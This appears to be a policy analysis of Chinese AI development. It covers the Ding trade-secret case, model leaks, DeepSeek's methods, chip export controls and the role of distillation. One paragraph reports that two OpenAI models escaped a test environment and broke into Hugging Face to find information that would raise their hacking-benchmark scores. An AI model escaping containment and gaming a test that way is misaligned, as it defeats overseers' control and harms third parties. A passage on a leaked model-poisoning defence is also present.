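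Ding was involved with two Chinese start-ups. Less than a month after his first upload, the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology emailed him about a job as chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares. Ding then spent five months in China and met investors on the company's behalf. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, to build software for managing large groups of AI chips. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, accepted Zhisuan, and a MiraclePlus affiliate agreed to invest in return for 7 percent of the company. Ding sent a Zhisuan chat group a document about Google's computing platform containing the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

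Google noticed nothing until Ding uploaded more files in December 2023, during another trip to China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and did not intend to leave, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier uploads. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned. Google searched his network history only after learning, on 29 December, that he had presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing the month before. It found the files he had been copying since May 2022. Its security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China.

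In March 2024 the authorities arrested Ding on four counts of stealing trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, with one count of each for every category of secret. The maximum sentence is 15 years for economic espionage and ten for theft, but to prove espionage prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. According to the Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, and an FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

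Seven months later, the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out Ding's espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that he upheld the seven theft convictions but found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. Ding had cited Chinese AI policy in a presentation to investors and promised to help China catch up in computing power when he applied to a Shanghai talent programme, but he did both in late 2023, months after copying most of the files. Chhabria said the evidence suggested only that by then Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

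On 1 September 2026 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives his fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000. According to *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (Rosen, 2026), sentencing guidelines suggested no more than six months in prison, which Chhabria considered too little for the seriousness of the offence. Ding is appealing his conviction.

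The US government has since acted against his backers. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports that in October the government sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment entities. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of their equity or debt, but do not freeze their assets.

There is no sign that Ding's files improved any Chinese model. Arguing for a lighter sentence, his lawyers cited Judge Chhabria's finding that their client never used the files to build a product and seemed unable to get his company started, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes Chhabria's ruling, which called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

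Before the acquittal, Mahmood told Congress that an encounter with Chinese intelligence officers had prompted the thefts. The Justice Department press release he cites for this mentions no such encounter, and Chhabria said that nothing at the trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties.

### Other leaks and break-ins

In early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and stole details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times revealed this in July 2024. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff and board at the time, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. No link to a Chinese developer has emerged.

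The first famous leak of model weights involved Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta offered the model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted the files on the internet forum 4chan. The leak probably has a Chinese connection, because the military researchers behind ChatBIT seem to have started from the original LLaMA, though they may have obtained it through Meta's application process. The leak gave Chinese developers little lasting advantage, because Meta published a better model, Llama 2, that July.

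Customers can leak weights too. In January 2024 the weights of an older model from the French company Mistral appeared online, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early customer had leaked them. Anyone in China could have downloaded them, but no Chinese developer is known to have built on them.

The source code of Claude Code leaked on 31 March 2026. The code contains no model weights, because the program runs on a customer's computer and sends requests to Claude. According to Lohn, it did contain a routine that Anthropic used to poison models trained to copy its product. He assumes that Chinese developers noticed the routine, which is likely since the code was public, but he gives no example of a developer who made use of it. A developer who knew how the poisoning worked could try to filter it out, so the leak may have weakened one of Anthropic's defences against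 distillation.

Hackers thought to be in China have also tried to get into OpenAI by sending its employees phishing emails. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that its defences kept the emails out of corporate inboxes. It named the group SweetSpecter, although Mahmood calls it "Diplomatic Specter". The attempt is better evidence of Chinese interest in AI companies than any of the leaks, but it doesn't show that anything was stolen.

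In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find information that would help them score better on a hacking benchmark, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026). Chinese hackers were not involved. OpenAI said the break-in did not compromise any customer data. Hugging Face used a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, to help investigate.

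A flaw that came to light in October 2026 could matter more for China. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Xint found it in OpenAI's compaction process, which shortens a long conversation so that a model can continue it. Xint's researchers moved reasoning traces from one model to another. A rival with access to the traces could have copied OpenAI's models more cheaply. Xint demonstrated the weakness but did not catch a Chinese developer using it.

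### Why China might steal a model now

Chinese hackers have been stealing American technology for more than 20 years. Titan Rain, the first case Lohn describes, was a series of attacks on the US government and its defence contractors. In 2009, hackers stole intellectual property from large American technology companies in Operation Aurora. When Barack Obama and Xi Jinping met in 2015, some people hoped China would stop spying for commercial gain. Lohn says he hears less of that optimism today, and that Beijing now seems to treat hacking as one of several ways to acquire technology, alongside recruiting experts and buying data. According to Mahmood, a state-backed group called Salt Typhoon broke into major American broadband providers in 2024 to spy on politicians.

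These operations show that Chinese hackers can get into large and well-defended organisations. AI companies may be easier targets. Lohn describes many of them as young firms with little experience of sophisticated espionage, and they have to give huge numbers of customers access to their technology.

Lohn argued that China had only limited reasons to steal American AI until recently, when models became good at hacking. When he testified, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview but was not offering it to the public. Outsiders could not test it or collect its answers, so in his view China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do. Withholding a model therefore prevents ordinary customers from distilling it, but makes theft more attractive by closing off an easier way to copy it.

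Companies with such models also have lists of unrepaired software flaws that are worth stealing. According to Lohn, Anthropic and others had thousands of newly discovered flaws waiting for repair. A spy agency that copied such a list could break into other systems without having the model. Each flaw becomes less useful to the agency as users install the repair, but Lohn notes that this can take a long time because some systems are hard to shut down or restart.

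Part of the motive for theft has since weakened, because models of similar strength are now sold to the public. But that motive returns whenever an American company builds a much stronger model and keeps it private.

Better Chinese models may also make theft easier. In April, Lohn said that a Chinese attacker had already used Anthropic's models to carry out a series of real break-ins. The techniques were ordinary, but AI let the attacker try many of them. At that time, six months before K3.1 Pro, Lohn still considered the danger that AI would greatly increase China's hacking ability "more hypothetical than realized".

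Lohn also sees reasons why China might hold back from stealing model weights. He thinks Chinese companies are mostly competing to spread cheap models that are good enough, while American companies are racing to build the best one. Beijing blocks American AI services, and according to Lohn it had not bought any of the chips that Washington began to allow in late 2025. Beijing worries that a foreign supplier could cut China off in a crisis or hide harmful behaviour in a model. Stealing the weights would prevent a cutoff, but any hidden trigger would come with them.

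### What the lack of a public case is worth

People who warn about Chinese theft have not publicly mentioned a stolen frontier model, though they have good reason to if they know of one. When Lohn listed what China had taken from American AI, he named smuggled chips, recruited experts and models trained on the answers of American models. The agencies' September advisory is about distillation.

Mahmood goes further than Lohn. He writes that insiders believe foreign states "regularly" steal the weights of frontier models, and repeats a joke among researchers at one American company that the company should call itself the leading Chinese AI lab. Both come from a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a consultancy. The insiders may know things they cannot publish, but Mahmood gives no example of a stolen model, and their belief is about hostile states in general, not only China.

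He also argues that Chinese spies could pressure researchers inside American companies. About 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions earned their undergraduate degrees in China, and Chinese law requires citizens to help the intelligence services. This shows how many people Beijing could approach, but it does not show how many have agreed to help. Ding, the only insider convicted so far in the cases described here, seems to have acted for his own profit.

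Victims don't always notice thefts or report them, which makes the lack of a public case weaker evidence. Google had records of Ding's transfers but took 19 months to discover the first ones, and it might have taken longer if he had not advertised his company to investors. OpenAI kept its 2023 break-in from the public for more than a year. A company whose best model was stolen would have even more reason to hide it, and intelligence agencies might keep quiet to protect their sources.

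The lack of a public case is better evidence against frequent theft than against occasional theft, because many thefts are harder to keep secret than one. Suppose, hypothetically, that each theft had a one-in-five chance of becoming public. A single theft would stay secret 80 percent of the time, but ten independent thefts would all stay secret only 11 percent of the time. The thefts would not be independent, however, if one hidden intruder copied model after model.

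The steady lag of Chinese models supports the same conclusion, but only about the companies that release them. A Chinese intelligence agency could steal a model and use it for hacking without sharing it with DeepSeek or Moonshot. Such a theft would be serious for American security, but it would not explain the progress of Chinese AI companies.

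## What have Chinese labs developed themselves, and on whose chips?

Chinese developers have invented methods that companies and researchers elsewhere now use, and DeepSeek has published good evidence that a model can learn to reason without copying another model's reasoning. They did most of this work on American-designed chips, which are the clearest way they depend on the West.

### Multi-head latent attention

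A language model uses information from earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. For each token, it computes a key, which works like a label, and a value, which holds the content. To generate a new token, the model compares a query with all the earlier keys and averages the values, giving the most weight to tokens whose keys match best. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in units called heads. The computer keeps the old keys and values in memory to avoid recomputing them. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token, and the chip has to read it to generate each new one.

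DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in 2024 to make the cache smaller. The model compresses the keys and values of all the heads into one short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and stores only that. It learns how to compress during training, along with everything else, so it learns which information is worth keeping. In V3 the latent vector has 512 numbers, and the model stores another 64 that record the token's position. At two bytes per number and 61 layers, one token takes:

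(512 + 64) × 2 × 61 = 70,272 bytes

V3 has 128 attention heads, and storing a full key and value for each would take about 4 million bytes per token, 57 times as much as it actually stores.

Other models also save memory, usually by letting several attention heads share their keys and values. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares V3 with two models that do this. The last column applies the paper's figures to a text of 100,000 tokens.

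| Model | Cache per token | Cache for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 7.0 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 32.8 GB |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 516 KB | 51.6 GB |

The three models also differ in size and number of layers, so the table does not isolate the effect of MLA. Zhao and colleagues also work for DeepSeek. But the saving is large. With a smaller cache, a chip can serve more customers at once or handle longer texts. A smaller cache also helps with reinforcement learning, where most of the computing goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks.

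The French company Mistral adopted MLA when it based its Large 3 model, released in December 2025, on V3's architecture.

### Compressed attention in DeepSeek V4

MLA makes each entry in the cache smaller. For V4, DeepSeek also reduced the number of entries, as it explains in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its technical report on the new models. Most layers alternate between two methods:

- Compressed sparse attention merges the entries at a ratio of four tokens to one. Each merged entry is a weighted average, and the model learns the weights. A small scoring network then picks the merged entries that seem most relevant to the next token, up to 1,024 of them in V4 Pro, and the model reads only those.
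- Heavily compressed attention merges 128 tokens into one entry and reads all of the merged entries.

A layer of the first type therefore compresses a text of one million tokens to 250,000 entries, of which the model reads 1,024. A layer of the second type compresses the same text to about 7,800 entries. Both types also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because recent words usually matter most.

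At one million tokens, V4 Pro needs 10 percent of the cache and 27 percent of the computation per token that its predecessor V3.2 needed, although it uses more parameters for each token. Merging 128 tokens into one cache entry must lose some detail, but DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro beat Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic tests with very long texts. On reasoning in general, DeepSeek puts V4 Pro about three to six months behind the frontier, a shorter lag than the eight months CAISI estimated.

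V4 also draws on both American and Chinese research. DeepSeek trained most of it with Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights that the American researcher Keller Jordan and others published in 2024. A Moonshot team adapted Muon to large language models in 2025, and DeepSeek built on both versions.

Moonshot addresses the growing cache with its own method, Kimi Delta Attention, which uses a memory of fixed size. *Complex KDA* (2026), a paper by researchers with Swiss, German and European Union funding, extends the method. This suggests scientific interest abroad, which is a weaker form of adoption than Mistral's.

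### GRPO

DeepSeek published GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1, in 2024. It is a simpler version of PPO, which OpenAI researchers published in 2017. PPO requires a second network, usually about as large as the model being trained, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. This is hard to predict when the only reward comes at the end of a long answer, and the extra network takes up memory and computing time. GRPO drops this network. It generates a group of answers to each question and values each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from its own and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If right answers are rewarded with 1 and wrong ones with 0, a right answer is valued more when fewer answers in the group are right.

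| Right answers out of 16 | Value of each right answer | Value of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

GRPO gives a lot of weight to a rare success on a hard question or a rare failure on an easy one. It also limits how much a single training step can change the model and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

GRPO has spread widely outside China. The American makers of Olmo 3 used a modified version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because dividing by it gives too much weight to questions that are very easy or very hard.

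### R1-Zero

DeepSeek used GRPO in the experiment that gives the best evidence on whether Chinese developers need American reasoning traces. The company trained V3-Base, which is V3 before any fine-tuning, by reinforcement learning alone. The instructions told the model only to write its reasoning first and then its answer. Simple rules checked the final answer and the format, and nothing judged the reasoning itself.

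The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024 over 10,400 training steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. It reached 86.7 percent when DeepSeek took the most common of 16 answers to each problem. Its answers became longer during training, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent.

Memorised solutions are unlikely to explain the improvement. V3-Base's training data runs to July 2024, after the 2024 AIME, so the model could have seen some solutions to that exam, although DeepSeek filtered out texts that matched the test questions. The 2024 Chinese national olympiad took place after the data ends, and R1-Zero scored 88.1 percent on it, compared with 43.2 percent for the ordinary V3.

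R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning. To make the more polished R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and added example answers to the training. It tested the model after each stage on benchmarks including AlpacaEval, which measures how much a judge prefers the model's answers to everyday requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
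|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| R1 after a few thousand examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
| R1 after 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| Final R1, after more reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

The examples made R1 much more pleasant to use than R1-Zero but hardly better at mathematics, and R1 did worse on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Even if DeepSeek had secretly included some of OpenAI's reasoning among the examples, that would explain little of R1's reasoning ability. DeepSeek reported these results itself, but outsiders can check the final scores because it published both models' weights.

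R1-Zero was also not fully independent of other models, because it learned without example reasoning only after pre-training. Its base model, V3-Base, had already picked up OpenAI answers from web pages. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base had also seen a lot of reasoning in texts about mathematics and programming, and thinks this helped it produce plausible attempts that reinforcement learning could then select from. DeepSeek doesn't say how much of the text came from other models, so the size of their contribution is unclear.

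The training data ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, so the OpenAI answers on those web pages would have come from older models such as GPT-4o, which solved only 9.3 percent of the AIME problems. Those answers may have shown the base model what a worked solution looks like, but R1-Zero went far beyond them.

### What the $5.6 million paid for

In its December 2024 technical report on V3, DeepSeek estimated that training the model cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pre-training accounted for $5.33 million, teaching the model to handle longer texts for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000.

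The figure is plausible for what it covers. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at about 250 billion operations per token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Over the reported pre-training hours, that is about 390 trillion operations per second for each chip, well within an H800's capacity. V3 was cheap to train partly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Llama-3.1 405B uses all its parameters and needs almost ten times as many operations per token.

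The reinforcement learning and fine-tuning that turned V3-Base into R1 cost another $294,000, calculated the same way. R1-Zero accounted for $202,000 of this, R1 itself for $82,000, and preparing examples for $10,000.

These sums are a small part of what it cost to develop the models. DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million figure for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries. If DeepSeek, like MiniMax and Z.ai, uses much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, the computing for V3 cost several times $5.6 million. Comparing the published figure with an American company's total budget is therefore misleading.

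NSA, CISA and the FBI object in their September advisory that the figure also omits the cost of distilled data. They are right if DeepSeek distilled American models for V3, but the answers would have cost little. The 800,000 examples DeepSeek used for R1 contain about 4 billion tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K3 launched at $15 per million output tokens, which *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) describes as an undiscounted price. At that rate, 4 billion tokens would cost about $60,000. The objection is stronger if it refers to the American companies' research, since a developer that buys answers gets some benefit from the teacher model without paying to create it.

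### Where the researchers come from

DeepSeek's researchers trained mostly in China. For a 2025 study, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford University traced the careers of more than 200 researchers who contributed to five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. American universities therefore helped train part of the team, but DeepSeek could recruit most of it in China.

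Other Chinese companies have hired senior people directly from American ones. In 2025 ByteDance recruited Wu Yonghui from Google, and Tencent recruited Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. Even if such people take no files, they know from experience what works at a leading lab. That could save a Chinese company many failed experiments, though nobody has measured how many.

Higher pay mostly draws researchers toward American labs. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI suspects that pay is part of the reason. However, DeepSeek has kept most of its researchers. A revised version of its R1 paper marks only five of about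 200 authors as having left.

### Nvidia chips: bought, smuggled and rented

Chinese methods have become less dependent on the West faster than Chinese hardware has. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, examined 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 and found that over 90 percent were trained on Western chips. The first model trained entirely on Chinese chips reportedly came out only in January 2024, from iFlytek, a Chinese speech technology company.

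Most of the Western chips reached China legally. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that Nvidia delivered roughly a million chips there in 2024, mainly H800s and H20s. Nvidia had weakened both to comply with export rules. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which calculate as fast as the H100s sold in the West but exchange data with other chips more slowly.

DeepSeek has since found ways to reduce the effect of slow connections. V4 splits its experts into small groups, so that a chip can compute with one group while the data for the next is still arriving. DeepSeek calculates that V4 Pro needs only one gigabyte per second of connection speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that faster connections bring little benefit beyond that. This makes export rules that target connection speed less effective, but a chip's computing speed still matters.

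The US government has changed its mind several times about which chips Nvidia may sell to China. It began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and told Nvidia in July that it would grant them. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). The bureau, which administers export controls, requires the seller to show that the sale won't reduce the supply to American customers and to have the product tested by an independent laboratory in the United States. According to Lohn, China had still bought none of these chips as of April.

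Smugglers supply chips that Nvidia may not sell to China at all. Blablová and Rahman estimate that tens of thousands were smuggled in 2024, a few percent of lawful deliveries, but the smuggled chips were better. The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), American authorities are investigating whether it diverted advanced Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to the Chinese executive who used to run the company. The criminal investigation is still open.

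Megaspeed also rents out computing power, which for years was the easier route. A Chinese company could use Nvidia chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing anything. A US rule from 2023, which the government restated in May 2026, required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But a data centre that wasn't Chinese-owned could buy the chips and let Chinese customers use them. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, called this "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions.

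### Huawei's alternatives

Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative, the Ascend series. The table compares Huawei's best chip as of July 2025 with Nvidia's B200, using Blablová and Rahman's figures from that month.

| | Huawei Ascend 910C | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second (16-bit) | about 750 trillion | 2,250 trillion |
| Memory speed | 3.2 TB per second | 8 TB per second |

The threefold difference in speed matters more because Huawei can't make enough chips. It reportedly made 200,000 of the earlier 910B in 2024, a fifth as many chips as Nvidia lawfully delivered to China that year, and aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Export controls prevent its manufacturer, SMIC, from buying the most advanced chip-making machines. Fewer than half of the chips SMIC made with a comparable process worked, versus 90 percent at TSMC in Taiwan.

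Even some of Huawei's own chips came from abroad. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC made more than 2 million of the main components for the 910B and shipped them to Huawei's shell companies after the controls began. TSMC says it obeyed the rules. It stopped supplying Sophgo, the Chinese customer linked to the shipments, when it learned of the problem.

Software is another obstacle. Developers have used Nvidia's CUDA since 2007, and most AI tools work with it. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2019 and has a reputation for crashes and poor documentation. Many Chinese companies therefore used Huawei chips to run finished models and saved their Nvidia chips for training. Huawei has sent engineers to large customers to help them convert their programs to CANN.

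There has been some progress since. DeepSeek tested V4's system for overlapping communication and computation on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and measured a speed-up of 50 to 73 percent for ordinary use, but the version it published is for CUDA. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training that updated all of the V4 models' weights on a large Huawei system. This is more demanding than running a finished model but takes far less computing than pre-training one like V4.

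### The compute gap

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch considers compute the most important factor in who can compete at the frontier. Good ideas narrow such a gap only if they help the company with fewer chips more than they help its rivals.

Epoch AI thinks a shortage of chips could encourage invention, because a company with few chips has more reason to try risky ideas that could save computing power. It cites MLA and GRPO as signs of good judgement at DeepSeek. However, it expects richer companies to innovate at least as fast, because they can run more experiments and hire the most sought-after researchers. Some improvements, such as the transformer, also save more computing power in larger training runs.

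The tenfold figure exaggerates the difference between the two countries because MiniMax and Z.ai are small compared with Alibaba and ByteDance, for which Epoch AI gives no comparable totals. More computing power doesn't guarantee a better model either. Epoch AI notes that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

Still, DeepSeek's record supports the argument that efficiency doesn't remove the need for chips. V4 Pro took about three times as much pre-training computation as V3, judging by their active parameters and training tokens. Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the compute gap had stayed roughly constant, and that this was why the capability gap had too. It thought neither gap was likely to narrow much in the next two or three years. The three-month lag that Raschka found in December suggests that Chinese companies have done somewhat better than Epoch thought,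 although he measured the gap differently.

### The November 2026 restrictions

A US government rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closed much of the rental route. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers.

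The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H800 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, but only 512 to turn V3-Base into R1-Zero. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips for reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero's, but not for pre-training on the scale of V3's. The limit applies to the combined performance of linked data centres, which makes it harder to spread one large training run over several sites.

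John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would help protect America's lead. It is too early to tell whether it will. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

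## How much of Chinese progress does distillation explain?

Distillation has probably brought Chinese models several months closer to the American frontier. There is much less evidence that it produced most of their ability, or that they would stop improving without it. People who say that Chinese AI depends "mainly" on distillation may mean any of three things:

- Most of what Chinese models can do came from American models' answers.
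- Chinese companies would be much further behind without those answers.
- Chinese progress would stop, or nearly stop, if the answers did.

Distillation can explain most of how close a company is to the frontier without explaining how fast it improves. Suppose a company is four months behind the frontier with distillation and would be ten months behind without it. Distillation then removes six months of the ten-month gap, but if the company lost access, it might still improve just as fast from further back.

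### The case that distillation matters a lot

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that Chinese advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". Its May policy paper on competition with China, *2028* (2026), argues more fully that Chinese developers have world-class talent but too few chips, and that they stay close to American developers by getting restricted chips through smuggling or foreign data centres and by distilling American models. If Washington closed off both routes, the paper argues, America might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead". Anthropic put America's lead as of May at several months or more.

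So Anthropic thinks the two workarounds together save Chinese labs a great deal of time. It doesn't say how much of that comes from distillation, or how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. The forecast is for 2028, and Anthropic expects the gap in computing power to widen by then whatever happens to distillation. The company also has a direct interest in both policies.

The best argument for Anthropic's view is that answers from an American model can replace chips. A developer that wants a million worked solutions needs a good enough model and the chips to run it, unless it buys the answers instead. Nathan Lambert, who doubts much of what American companies say about distillation, agrees on this point. He writes in Interconnects that distillation is a shortcut to more computing power, and that getting into a banned API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips.

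Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the company's own experiments found large gains from distillation in coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than Chinese developers had collected. The gains also spread to subjects the exchanges hardly mentioned. This fits the Shanghai experiment with o1, in which training on mathematics changed a model's answers to other questions. But Anthropic published no scores, so readers can't tell how large the gains were, and they also can't tell what size of model it tested.

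American officials suggest that Chinese progress could falter without distillation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that companies building on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models as detection of distillation improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### The case that developers could replace it

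Lambert thinks distillation helps Chinese developers but would not call it "a crucial factor" in what they achieve after pre-training. He says the benefit varies a lot by subject. A developer entering a field where it has no training data can improve very quickly by collecting a frontier model's answers. In mathematics, many models are now good, so a developer has many possible teacher models to choose from.

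Lambert also thinks distillation's contribution is shrinking. Before developers used reinforcement learning on a large scale, fine-tuning on examples supplied most of what a model gained after pre-training. Now, Lambert writes, reinforcement learning accounts for a growing share of the final performance. Developers can also use good open-weight models as teachers instead of Claude and GPT. If a Chinese developer trained a model on Claude's outputs last year and published it, others can now learn from that model without using Claude, and a new restriction on Claude can't remove what the model has already learned.

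Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the strongest claim that Chinese developers could do without answers from American models. He regards distilled data as a "cold start", a way to start reinforcement learning. He thinks the large gains come afterwards, when the hard problems are building varied practice tasks, checking answers reliably and stopping the model from cheating the checks. Zyphra also distils other companies' models, so he has direct experience of the practice but also a reason to defend it.

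Millidge describes two substitutes for distillation. One is to pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Western developers spend billions of dollars on companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which hire experts in mathematics, medicine or finance to do this. Chinese companies could hire Chinese experts for the same work, but he thinks they prefer distillation because it is much cheaper and nearly as good.

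The other substitute is rejection sampling. The model attempts each problem many times, the developer keeps the attempts that turn out right, and the model trains on those before trying again. If the model has a chance p of solving a problem on one attempt, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of producing a usable example, 16 attempts give a 15 percent chance of getting at least one, and 256 attempts give a 92 percent chance. A developer can therefore replace a teacher model with more attempts, but this takes computing power, which Chinese companies lack. If the chance per attempt is close to zero, extra attempts hardly help, and the developer needs examples from somewhere else. Millidge's argument is convincing for fields in which Chinese models are already fairly good, and R1-Zero shows that this approach can work.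 The argument is weaker for new fields, where Lambert sees the largest benefit from distillation.

Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese developers in 2026, argues in his newsletter, Interconnected, that distillation is a way to fix a shortage of data. Independent developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax need it most because they have little data of their own, while Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can draw on their other businesses. Xu found no full-fledged Chinese equivalent of Scale or Mercor, and one team told him that the Chinese data suppliers it tried were a waste of time. Millidge's first substitute therefore hardly exists yet. Xu thinks it could develop soon after demand appeared, because data labelling is an easy business to enter, and that an effective ban on distillation would set the independents back only temporarily.

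Anthropic's September figures count against part of Xu's argument. Xu knew of no accusation against the large groups when he wrote, but Anthropic has since attributed the largest distillation campaign it reported to Alibaba and a small one to Xiaomi. Alibaba's heavy use doesn't prove great need, since it may simply have had the money to collect more. But the Xiaomi case shows that having users' data doesn't make a teacher model unnecessary. According to Anthropic, Xiaomi saved its own customers' conversations and ran them through Claude to turn them into better training material.

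### How much text did the exchanges contain?

After Anthropic's first disclosure, Lambert estimated how much training text the exchanges could have produced. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, which he helped to build, had 20 billion tokens. He considered a tenfold increase on that reasonable, so he thought the exchanges could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its V4 model, and suspected they were a small team's experiment.

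Anthropic's newer counts make those figures look small. The table applies Lambert's assumption to both disclosures.

| Developer | Period | Exchanges | Tokens, in billions | Compared with Olmo 3's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 | 0.1 to 0.2 times |
| Moonshot | Reported in February | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 | 2 to 4 times |
| MiniMax | Reported in February | 13 million | 130 to 325 | 7 to 16 times |
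| Xiaomi | 20 days, March and April | 400,000 | 4 to 10 | 0.2 to 0.5 times |
| Z.ai | 17 days, June and July | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 | 2 to 4 times |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 121 to 303 | 6 to 15 times |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 230 to 575 | 12 to 29 times |
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1,510 to 3,775 | 76 to 189 times |

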